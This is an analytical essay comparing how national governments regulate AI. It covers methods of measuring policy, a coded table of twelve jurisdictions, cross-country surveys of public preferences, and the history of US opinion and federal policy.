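Counting AI laws is the easiest way to compare governments, but an "AI law" can be anything from a ban to a statement of good intentions. Japan has a general AI law and China doesn't, so a count gives Japan one and China zero. Yet *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. The Japanese government can ask a company for information, give it guidance and publicise its failure to comply. China regulates recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI through separate rules. According to CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*, companies that break these rules risk fines, suspension of their services or criminal proceedings. A chatbot company therefore has far more legal duties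 in China than in Japan, even though Japan has the higher count.

Counting "regulations" instead of laws doesn't help, because governments use that word loosely too. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) points out that Britain's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" has no legally binding requirements, while the EU uses "regulation" for an act backed by fines. In 2024, Australia published a voluntary safety standard with ten "guardrails" and a paper proposing mandatory ones. A policy tracker could list both documents, though neither placed a duty on any private company.

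Databases also depend on what governments choose to report. The fullest is the AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In *Building Trust in AI*, Aaronson compared its entries with governments' own websites and found discrepancies. For some programmes she found no evidence that the government had done anything, and for others the links were dead, though that may only mean that somebody redesigned a website. Governments had evaluated fewer than 1% of the listed programmes. A count based on these entries partly measures how keen officials are to report programmes.

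### Coding strategies

National AI strategies set out what governments say they will do about AI. In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) coded all 1,829 policy measures in the strategies of 22 countries and the EU. Financial measures were by far the largest group. The strategies contained 816 public investments but only 158 direct regulations, and some of those regulations, such as immigration rules to attract skilled workers, had little to do with safety.

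China's strategy had the most measures, at 219, followed by Japan's at 164. Austria's had 10, and Sweden's and France's had 21 each. These totals are a poor measure of effort, since one government may list ten training courses separately and another may list them as a single programme.

The mix of measures is more informative. Djeffal and colleagues compared each strategy with four ideal types. An entrepreneurial state invests in AI and builds networks around it, while a regulatory state makes binding rules and sets up bodies to oversee them. A market-oriented state leaves development to companies and offers them incentives, and a self-regulation-promoting state encourages industry to police itself. A score close to 1 means that a strategy closely resembles the type, and a score below 0.5 means that it doesn't. These are the scores for six of the countries:

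| Strategy | Entrepreneurial | Regulatory | Market-oriented | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Netherlands | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Hungary | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Russia | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Sweden | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| United States | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

In their AI strategies, democracies and autocracies didn't form separate groups. China planned to govern AI much as the Netherlands did, and Russia's plans were more like Sweden's than like China's. Most governments also didn't choose between promoting AI and regulating it. Thirteen strategies resembled the entrepreneurial type and thirteen the regulatory type, including ten that resembled both.

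Djeffal and colleagues also found that about 22% of all measures referred to the responsible development of AI, for example by protecting rights or involving the people affected. The share was well above average in Germany, Lithuania and the Nordic countries other than Sweden, and below average in Russia, Estonia and Japan. The strategies of China and Russia contained almost no measures to involve the public, but the same was true of Sweden, Estonia and Japan.

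The weakness of this method is that a strategy is only a plan, and is often partly promotional. Russia's AI strategy, for example, proposes a limited role for the state, but few people would describe the state's role in the Russian economy that way. All these strategies also predate ChatGPT, so they show what governments put first when few voters had an opinion about AI.

### Tracing money

Spending is more reliable evidence of a government's priorities than a strategy, but governments rarely publish comparable figures. Singapore has committed S$1 billion of public money to AI over five years. The EU's InvestAI initiative has a target of €200 billion, but that includes private investment the EU hopes to attract. By March 2026, India had more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, available through a government portal. South Korea's figure is larger, at 260,000, but it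 comes from a plan shared between government and industry. Ranking these governments by their announcements would mix public money already spent with promised money and private investment.

Figures for private investment are easier to find. Prabhakar and colleagues cite $109.1 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. The gap reflects the size of American companies, and the figures exclude Chinese state funding, so they can't show which government cares more about AI.

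Even perfect spending records would understate the priority governments give to regulation. Building a public supercomputer may cost a government hundreds of millions, while a rule that makes companies spend the same amount on safety tests costs it only the salaries of a few inspectors. Budgets are therefore more useful for comparing different ways of promoting AI, or for checking whether a regulator has any staff, than for comparing the priority given to growth and to safety. They also tend to understate the importance of national security, because much military spending on AI is secret.

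### Scoring legal duties

The most demanding method is to read the legal texts and score what they require. Prabhakar and colleagues propose doing this for everything a national government has adopted on AI by a fixed date, not just its best-known law. Their framework has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic benefit. Scorers rate each criterion from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision) and must cite the provision behind each score.

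The framework separates how binding a rule is from how detailed it is. Looking only at specific AI instruments, Prabhakar and colleagues would give the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act a 5 for legal force. They would give Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework a 2, because companies are free to ignore it, though it may still explain good practice more clearly than either law.

An overall score would be a poor guide to priorities. Each category counts for 20% by default, so a country that scores 5 on safety, 1 on social and economic benefit and 3 on everything else gets 0.2 × (5 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 3. A country that scores 1 on safety and 5 on social and economic benefit, with the same scores elsewhere, also gets 3, though its government has the opposite priorities. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing category scores before totals. They have not yet scored complete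 national records, so the framework does not yet provide a ranking of countries.

If the scorer can't tell whether a provision exists, they leave the item out of the average instead of giving it a 1. This is fair to governments whose documents are hard to translate, but it could inflate the scores of secretive ones. For example, a government with scores of 4, 4 and 1 averages 3, but its average rises to 4 if the scorer can't find the documents behind the 1. To address this, the framework also reports how much of the record the scorer could assess.

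Scorers can also mistake political control for safety. Under China's 2024 safety requirements for generative AI, developers must check at least 4,000 random items of training data and make sure at least 96% are free of "illegal or unhealthy information". The listed risks range from discrimination to content that undermines socialist core values. A scorer would have to rate these rules as very precise, and might easily classify all of them as safety rules.

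*Comparing Apples to Oranges* classifies regulations instead of scoring them. Its eleven metrics include whether a measure is law yet, whom it covers, who enforces it, what the penalties are, whether it applies before or after a product's release, and whether it targets a technology or its uses. The paper classifies both the EU and China as regulating mainly before release, but this metric records only how they intervene, not what they want to prevent. Such records also go out of date quickly. The paper covers five early measures, from the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil. By the time it was published, only two were in force, because President Trump had revoked the American measure, Canada's bill had stalled and Brazil's was still in the legislature.

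The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, publishes the AI and Democratic Values Index, which rates 80 countries on how well their policies and practices fit international principles on rights and democracy. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) reports that Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain lead the ranking. Canada had just failed to pass its AI bill, and Britain has no general AI law, so the index clearly doesn't measure binding rules. It is also a poor test of whether democracies have different AI policies, because democratic values are part of the score and democracies should do well almost by definition.

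### Twelve jurisdictions in late 2026

A simple code for legal force avoids some of these problems. It has four categories:

- **General law in force:** a law covers AI across the economy and places duties on companies, with penalties.
- **Adopted but delayed:** such a law exists, but the authorities have put off its main duties or its penalties.
- **Particular uses:** no general law exists, but binding rules cover certain kinds of AI.
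- **Voluntary only:** AI policy consists of guidance, strategies, or laws without penalties for companies.

The code covers only rules written for AI. It leaves out data protection law, rules for online platforms and criminal law, which apply to some uses of AI in nearly every country.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument and date | Stated aim | Does it bind companies? | Code | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
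| Vietnam | AI law, passed December 2025 | Develop AI and manage its risks | Yes, from March 2026 | General law in force | End of 2025 |
| Kazakhstan | AI law, signed November 2025 | Develop AI and protect rights | Yes, from January 2026 | General law in force | End of 2025 |
| EU | AI Act, 2024, amended July 2026 | Single market, innovation, and protection of health, safety and rights | Yes, but high-risk duties wait until 2027–28 | Adopted but delayed | October 2026 |
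| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Develop AI and establish trust | Yes, but most fines wait | Adopted but delayed | August 2026 |
| China | Generative AI measures, 2023, and related rules | Innovation, security and social stability | Yes | Particular uses | August 2026 |
| United States (federal) | Executive Order 14179 and AI Action Plan, 2025 | American leadership, fewer barriers | No | Voluntary only | September 2026 |
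| Britain | White Paper, 2023, and AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | Innovation and wider adoption | No | Voluntary only | August 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Productivity and social needs | No penalties | Voluntary only | August 2026 |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Inclusive growth with light rules | No | Voluntary only | August 2026 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Limit risks, in tiers like the EU's | Not yet law | Voluntary only | May 2025 |
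| Canada | AI and Data Act, proposed 2022 | Control high-impact systems | Never passed | Voluntary only | May 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | National AI Strategy 2031, adopted 2019 | Become a world leader in AI | No | Voluntary only | End of 2025 |

The EU fits its category only roughly, because much of the AI Act already applies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, dates the first bans to February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to August 2025. Most other rules, and enforcement, followed in August 2026. The remaining duties, on high-risk systems, are the largest part. They will apply in December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and in August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

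South Korea's law imposes different duties on "high-impact" AI, which it defines by use, and "high-performance" AI, which it defines partly by the amount of computing used to train it. The duties are in force, but the grace period on most fines has not ended.

At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary commitments and agencies' existing powers. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the president and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards in September 2026. The standards include independent audits, and the president plans a ten-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Individual states have binding rules for particular uses, so an American company may face more legal duties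 than the table suggests.

Britain asks existing regulators to apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, using their current powers. India's guidelines propose an AI safety institute and a database of incidents, but create no penalties. Brazil's Senate had approved its AI bill by 2025. If the Chamber of Deputies has since passed it, Brazil moves up the table.

Vietnam's law sorts AI systems by risk and gives those already in use at least a year to comply. Kazakhstan's law bans some practices, including social scoring, and requires labels on AI-generated content. How strictly each government enforces its law matters more than the text, and neither law is old enough to have much of an enforcement record. The United Arab Emirates has a charter of AI principles but no general AI law.

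Whether autocracies or democracies are more likely to have binding rules on AI can depend on whether the EU's AI Act is counted as one decision or 27. China, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the Emirates are autocracies by any of the usual indices, and three of the four have binding rules. If India counts as a democracy, the other eight jurisdictions are democracies, and only two of them have such rules. Those eight include the EU as a single jurisdiction. Counting its 27 members separately, and all of them as democracies, raises the figure to 28 of 34.

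Stated aims distinguish governments even less well, because almost every government claims to want both innovation and protection. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law, in one sentence, as both a response to the risks of AI and a way for Europe to lead globally. Priorities are clearer when the two goals conflict. For example, the EU delayed its high-risk rules rather than make companies bear the cost of complying before technical standards were ready.

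### Have governments softened their rules?

Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, argue that the United States, the EU and China have all moved since 2024 towards softer regulation that puts innovation ahead of precaution, despite describing the problem differently. In the policy documents that Mark and Morison studied, the United States was concerned about an "innovation gap", the EU about a lack of trust, and China about stability. If this is right, governments were relaxing their rules while public worry was rising in many countries, which would be strong evidence that governments' priorities do not follow their publics' fears.

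The United States fits the argument best. In 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and ordered a new plan to remove barriers to AI development. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes a later White House proposal to go further by overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The proposal had not become law by July 2026.

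Some American policy has moved the other way. A June 2026 order, summarised in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models and strengthen cyber defences. Together with the September standards, it suggests that federal interest in safety has revived, but mainly through national security measures and voluntary promises.

The EU's AI rules are now softer than it had planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended them, delayed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those on AI in regulated products by a year. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether some systems count as high-risk. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

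EU rules are, however, much stricter than they were at the start of 2025, when none of the AI Act's bans or duties applied. Many apply now. The amendment also added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the amendment gives the EU's AI Office a bigger role in enforcement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the changes as a broad pause.

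Critics who wanted lighter rules agree that little has changed in substance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act overregulates and calls the amendment "more cosmetic than real" because it mostly postpones duties. If the EU postpones them again, the delay could still become a retreat. The technical standards that companies need had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

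China fits the argument worst. It stopped work on a general AI law, and in August 2025 it launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy. But in September 2025 it expanded its labelling rules to require both visible and hidden markers on some synthetic content, and in January 2026 AI provisions in its Cybersecurity Law took effect. Mark and Morison's documents end in early 2025, so their analysis couldn't cover these rules. China now has more binding rules on AI than it had in 2024, even if its officials talk more about growth.

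Most of the other nine jurisdictions don't show a general softening either. Since the end of 2024, South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have adopted their first general AI laws, all with penalties, and Japan has adopted one without penalties. Canada's failed bill is consistent with softening. Britain has put more stress on growth, but it had no binding general rules to soften. Official language has probably shifted towards innovation in many places, as Mark and Morison found, while legal duties on AI companies have grown in number. Governments could therefore appear to be moving away from a worried public in a study that codes speeches and strategies, but towards it in one that scores legal duties.

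## Comparisons of public preferences with AI policy across countries

Very few studies compare public opinion with AI policy in several countries. The most thorough is *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in which the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what kind of AI regulation they preferred. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach is closest to what people want and the American approach is furthest from it. Their survey results are fairly solid for most of the seven countries. Their conclusion about governments is less certain because it depends on how one summarizes each government's policy and whose preferences one compares it with.

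### Choosing between invented proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025. In this type of experiment, people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would regulate AI at the national or international level.

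Three features with two options each make eight possible proposals. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

People picked proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. The gaps between government and firms, and between international and national rules, were about 3 points each. The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety over innovation when offered both, because in three out of seven pairs the two proposals had the same purpose. In the remaining pairs, people must have picked safety about 61% of the time.

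Even so, many people don't seem to have felt strongly. Respondents picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so the order on the screen mattered almost as much as the choice between safety and innovation. The order was random, which keeps this from biasing the results. By the published estimates, the least popular combination of features averaged about 4.5 out of 7 and the most popular 4.8, both on the supportive side of neutral.

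The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI at work, in policing and in warfare. People favoured governments over firms to write the rules for policing and warfare, but had no clear view on who should write them for work. Their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

People who saw AI as a risk prioritized safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity, while being on the left or the right made no clear difference. But seeing AI as a risk correlated only weakly with agreeing that it "requires regulation" (0.11 across individuals), since plenty of people want rules without being worried about AI and some worried people don't want them.

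### Seven publics

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being picked. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
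| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

China's preference for safety narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.072), and so does India's. Both are significant without the survey weights, which Lundgren and Tallberg used to make each sample resemble the country's population. This difference matters little, because the Chinese preference is only about 1 point, compared with 22 in Britain. A government could learn almost nothing from a preference that small, even if it is real.

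Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7, so their indifference between safety and innovation doesn't reflect a dislike of rules. They seem to want the state to manage AI but to care much less about its aims in doing so. Indian respondents supported regulation least, averaging 4.8, but were still in favour on average.

Of the seven countries, V-Dem classes only two as autocracies, and their publics care least about putting safety first. This fits Kiss and Rosa-García's finding that people in less democratic countries are more accepting of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg prefer the explanation that people in developing countries with large AI sectors put more weight on economic growth. They also suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to self-regulation because their states are less equipped to govern complex technology, and that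 the Chinese and Americans are less supportive of international rules because their countries lead in AI. These explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test any of them.

The samples also have weaknesses. All the respondents came from an online panel, and only 3% of the British and 5% of the Indians had a low level of education. The weights correct for this by counting a few people heavily, with the most heavily weighted Indian counting about 60 times as much as the least. About 39% of all respondents, and 53% of Indians, failed a check on whether they were reading the questions properly. People who passed gave similar answers with slightly stronger preferences, so inattention probably made preferences look weaker without changing their direction. Still, the Indian figures deserve less confidence than the German ones.

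### The elite gap

Governments may listen more to the well-off, whose preferences on AI differ in some respects from other people's. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not clearly differ on international rules.

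A government that followed its elite would therefore put somewhat less weight on safety than most people want. But it wouldn't leave regulation to the companies, because the elite like this idea less than everyone else does. These elite views can't easily explain the American approach.

The gap may also partly reflect which countries the elite respondents come from. Only about 13% of the German, British and American respondents had a high income, compared with 35% of the Chinese and 48% of the Indians. Even if every high-income respondent in the three richer countries counted as elite, more than half of the elite group would come from the other four countries. China and India have the weakest preference for safety, and China has the strongest preference for government control. An elite group with many Chinese and Indian members would therefore show the reported gap even if elites in each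 country agreed with the rest of the public there. The published comparison pools all seven countries and wasn't in the plan Lundgren and Tallberg preregistered. Comparing elites with the public within each country would show how much of the gap comes from the mix of countries.

### Matching the proposals to real governments

To compare opinion with policy, Lundgren and Tallberg estimated how often people would pick each of the eight possible proposals, then matched three of them to real approaches. These are the estimates for all seven countries together:

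| Purpose | Who develops it | Level | Chance of being picked | Real approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Government | International | 59% | EU AI Act, OECD AI Principles |
| Safety | Firms | International | 56% | G7 Hiroshima AI Process |
| Safety | Government | National | 56% | |
| Safety | Firms | National | 53% | |
| Innovation | Government | International | 47% | |
| Innovation | Firms | International | 44% | |
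| Innovation | Government | National | 44% | |
| Innovation | Firms | National | 41% | Current US approach |

The ranking of the EU as closest and the United States as furthest depends on these matches, which are reasonable but involve judgement. The AI Act is also meant to build a single market and encourage innovation, and treating that as its main purpose would lower its figure from 59% to 47%. The American government endorsed voluntary safety standards in September 2026, after the paper appeared. If that makes safety the purpose of its policy, the American figure rises from 41% to 53%. Making both changes would reverse the ranking. Few people would reclassify the AI Act this way, but the experiment can't represent a government that pursues more than one goal at once.

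The experiment also leaves out whether a rule is binding, so the AI Act, which comes with fines, appears in the same row as the OECD's voluntary principles. The AI Act does not cover military AI, though a third of the experiment's choices were about warfare.

A bigger problem in judging whether governments follow their own publics is that the table averages seven publics. Chinese respondents prefer national rules, yet Lundgren and Tallberg fault China for regulating nationally because people generally prefer international rules. In the estimates for China alone, the two favourite combinations are government rules at the national level, aimed at safety (58%) or at innovation (57%), which fairly describes what China has. Germans' favourite is the EU-style proposal, which they would pick 65% of the time. Americans would pick the American-style proposal only 40% of the time and the EU-style one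 60%.

Among the three powers, AI policy matches public preferences worst in the United States, a democracy, and about as well in China, an autocracy, as in the EU. This comparison shows how closely policy matches opinion, but it is little evidence of whether governments respond to opinion. Chinese people may prefer government control because it is what they know, or because it is the safe answer to give. The AI Act and the order that set the current American course were also both in place before December 2025, so the preferences in the survey can't have caused them.

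The British and German publics gave almost identical answers on all three features, yet Germany is subject to the EU's AI Act and Britain has no general AI law. Differences in these preferences therefore don't explain the difference in law. The most obvious possible explanation is Germany's EU membership.

### When the question mentions a cost

People in the experiment who chose safety gave up only a proposal to promote innovation. In autumn 2025, YouGov's *European Political Monthly* presented a more explicit trade-off in seven EU countries. Respondents chose whether it was more important to have effective regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or to let companies develop the technology freely. Depending on the country, 55% to 73% chose regulation and only 11% to 20% chose free development. The prospect of slower development evidently didn't deter most respondents from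 choosing regulation, but it is a vague drawback, and many people may not see it as one at all. A question about higher prices or lost jobs would be a harder test of their support.

A second comparison, AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), reports a Dutch research programme's April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Asked what AI regulation should protect, people in all six countries chose human rights most often. They wanted governments to decide when AI is safe, and didn't want companies to develop it without restrictions. AlgoSoc contrasts this with the turn to deregulation in the United States and the EU, and notes that a 25-page EU plan for AI mentions innovation 62 times.

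That contrast is between public opinion and official language, which had shifted further than the law. Respondents also wanted only high-risk systems regulated, which is close to what the AI Act does, and many were ambivalent. The American half of the contrast is better supported, since the US government did revoke binding requirements.

### A worked comparison of concern and rules

Pew's figures on concern and the previous section's codes for legal force allow a rough comparison of a few more countries. It is an illustration of how such comparisons work, not a finding about the world.

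Eight of the coded jurisdictions have a Pew figure, counting the EU, with the median of its nine surveyed members (35%) as the EU figure. Pew's 2025 survey didn't cover Vietnam, Kazakhstan, China or the United Arab Emirates, so the comparison includes no closed autocracies and no countries with a general AI law fully in force. A rank correlation compares the order of the countries on the two measures. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tied countries each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

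| Jurisdiction | Mainly concerned | Rank for concern | Code | Rank for legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 1 | Voluntary only | 5.5 |
| Brazil | 48% | 2 | Voluntary only | 5.5 |
| Canada | 45% | 3 | Voluntary only | 5.5 |
| Britain | 39% | 4 | Voluntary only | 5.5 |
| EU | 35% | 5 | Adopted but delayed | 1.5 |
| Japan | 28% | 6 | Voluntary only | 5.5 |
| India | 19% | 7 | Voluntary only | 5.5 |
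| South Korea | 16% | 8 | Adopted but delayed | 1.5 |

The correlation between the rankings on concern and legal force across the eight jurisdictions is −16 / √(42 × 24) = −0.50. The numerator is the sum of eight products, one for each jurisdiction, found by multiplying its differences from the average rank of 4.5 on the two measures. South Korea, for example, contributes 3.5 × (−3) = −10.5. In the denominator, 42 and 24 are the sums of the squared differences for concern and legal force.

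On the face of it, the more worried a public is, the weaker its AI rules. But there are only 28 ways to place two "adopted but delayed" codes among eight jurisdictions, and 8 of them give a correlation at least this far from zero. Pure chance would therefore produce a result this strong 29% of the time. The number also moves a long way with small changes in method:

| Version | Cases | Rank correlation |
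|---|---|---|
| EU as one case | 8 | −0.50 |
| Nine EU members counted separately | 16 | −0.17 |
| EU as one case, high-income jurisdictions only | 6 | −0.62 |
| EU as one case, Brazil's bill becomes law with a delayed start | 8 | −0.17 |
| EU as one case, South Korea recoded as voluntary only | 8 | −0.08 |
| Nine EU members separately, South Korea recoded as voluntary only | 16 | +0.04 |

The EU could reasonably be counted as one case or as nine. The nine members compared here share one law, so they didn't make independent decisions, but each has its own public and had a say in the law. Concern ranges from 29% in Germany to 50% in Italy under the same act, so no correlation could show AI rules following opinion more closely in one member than in another.

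Dropping Brazil and India, a crude control for income, strengthens the correlation, so income doesn't seem to produce its negative sign. Six cases are too few for a better control. Recoding South Korea has the largest effect and is enough by itself to eliminate a moderate correlation. A coder who cared about enforcement could defend that change because the country has deferred fines.

The choice of opinion measure matters too. Adding the people who were equally concerned and excited barely changes the first correlation, which becomes −0.51. With Lundgren and Tallberg's measure, the preference for safety over innovation, the correlation is −0.07 across six cases. This comparison includes China again, uses Germany to represent the EU, and excludes South Africa because it has no code. The correlation becomes −0.34 if China's rules for particular uses are ranked above the EU's delayed general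 law, which isn't unreasonable, since China's rules are in force.

Even with better arithmetic, the comparison couldn't show whether public worry affected the rules. The EU and South Korea passed their laws before Poushter and colleagues' first interviews outside the United States, and the other six jurisdictions all have voluntary codes.

### How a negative correlation can hide responsiveness

Timing also matters because, as the thermostatic model implies, the publics of responsive governments may end up asking for the least.

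Suppose that people in four countries all want AI rules with a strictness of 60 out of 100, and that each government, starting from no rules, closes half of the remaining gap every year. One government is about to start, and the others started one, two and three years ago, so their rules now stand at 0, 30, 45 and 52.5. If a pollster asks how much more regulation people want, the answers are 60, 30, 15 and 7.5. The correlation between the strictness of existing rules and the demand for more regulation is −1, even though all four publics want the same level of strictness.

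The same results could also occur if all four governments ignored their publics and had rules of 0, 30, 45 and 52.5 because of trade, lobbying or accident. The pollster would get the same four answers and the same correlation of −1, so a single survey can't distinguish complete responsiveness from complete indifference. A second survey a year later could. If the governments were responsive, their rules would have risen to 30, 45, 52.5 and 56.25, and every public would be asking for half as much as before. If they were indifferent, the rules and the publics' answers would be unchanged.

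How far this applies to AI depends on the survey question. If strict rules lower the general concern that Pew measures, the negative correlation in the worked example could be a sign that policy works. The conjoint experiment is less affected because it measures what people want regulation to look like, not whether they want more of it. Germans preferred safety nearly as strongly as Britons did, despite the AI Act. Either the act hadn't satisfied them, few had noticed it, or the question doesn't measure satisfaction.

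Americans have answered a question closer to the thermostatic one, which is whether people want more or less regulation than they have. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of them said federal AI regulation would not go far enough, while 27% said it would go too far. "Not far enough" was the more common of these two answers in all 50 states. We would expect this result if the government had done less than the public wants, but also if people had little idea what the government had done.

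### Regressions on regime type

A regression with dozens of countries could in principle separate the effect of democracy from those of income and other causes. The closest thing to this for AI policy is an undergraduate thesis at McMaster University in Canada, *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy* (McIlvaney, 2025). McIlvaney used 2,010 policy entries from 69 countries in the OECD's database, covering 2016 to 2023, to test whether a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index predicted its number of entries. The analysis controlled for income per head, government effectiveness, government capacity for digital services, and general differences between countries and years.

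Democracy had no statistically significant effect on the total number of AI policies or on the number in any of the OECD's four categories, with p-values from 0.2 to 0.6. The estimates suggest that the most democratic countries adopt about half as many policies as the least democratic, but they are so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or in the opposite direction. McIlvaney rightly calls the result inconclusive, and it shouldn't be read as evidence that regime type makes no difference.

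The data were unlikely to give a clear answer. Democracy scores usually change little in eight years, so most of the information comes from comparing the 69 countries with each other, however many policies each one lists. The OECD's database also has the usual weaknesses of policy counts, and only 372 of its entries fall under "guidance and regulation", a category that also includes voluntary standards. The data end before the EU adopted the AI Act, and McIlvaney excluded the EU's own entries because the EU has no democracy score.

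Digital capacity predicted policy better than democracy did. Countries with more developed online government had significantly more entries in three of the four categories, all except guidance and regulation. Perhaps capable administrations do more about AI, or perhaps they just report more of what they do to the OECD.

The thesis has no measure of public opinion, so it tests whether regime type matters, not whether policy follows the public. Adding opinion data would remove most of the sample, because the largest comparable surveys of concern cover fewer than 50 countries. Policy records are no longer the limiting factor. *AI legislation*, from the consumer website Comparitech, ranks 178 countries by their existing and pending laws, although pending bills aren't policy.

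Other quantitative research addresses related questions. The political scientist Fernando Filgueiras used a method for identifying combinations of conditions associated with an outcome, and found that authoritarian countries did better at developing AI. This may partly reflect their governments' priorities, but AI development also depends on talent and money.

*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tracked attention to AI over time instead of comparing countries at one moment. Regulation accelerated most when news coverage of AI was most enthusiastic, which is some evidence against the idea that governments regulate because people are afraid. But the analysis's tests couldn't establish whether public attention predicts regulation, or whether laws, news coverage and new AI capabilities were all simply rising together.

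## Case histories: the United States, the European Union and Britain

A record of opinion and policy over several years may show which changed first. Our World in Data notes that such records are rare for AI. The United States has the best one. For the European Union and Britain, researchers must piece opinion together from polls that asked different questions.

### American opinion and federal policy

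Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed close to that since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The 2021 figure is slightly less comparable because the question that year also included a statement that AI programs are designed to learn tasks humans typically do (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

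Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months, from mid-December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to the start of August 2023. The "equally concerned and excited" group shrank by 10 points and the mainly excited group by 5, so most of the newly worried probably had mixed feelings before.

The national figure has stayed flat since then because two large shifts nearly cancelled out. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has also risen, from 61% two years ago to 73% now. Older Americans are more likely to vote, so a politician who looked only at likely voters might have seen concern about AI stay level or even fall.

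Federal policy changed direction more than once over the same period.

| Date | Federal action | Direction | Latest Pew figure for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to report on their training | More oversight | 52% |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | Less oversight | 51% |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws and a plan for a national framework | Less oversight | 50% |
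| September 2026 | President Trump and AI companies sign voluntary safety standards | More oversight, by consent | 52% |

Public concern stayed between 50% and 52%, so it can't explain why policy changed direction. It could still have influenced one of these decisions, most plausibly the 2023 order, which came about three months after Pew recorded the jump in concern. Mark and Morison go further, saying that rising public concern prompted both the order and the EU's AI Act.

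That is plausible for the order but hard to establish. The White House published a non-binding set of AI rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and secured safety promises from leading AI companies in July 2023, days before Pew's August survey began, so officials were already moving in this direction. Mark and Morison also describe the open letters and talk of extinction that filled the news in 2023. Those warnings reached voters and White House staff at the same time and may have influenced both.

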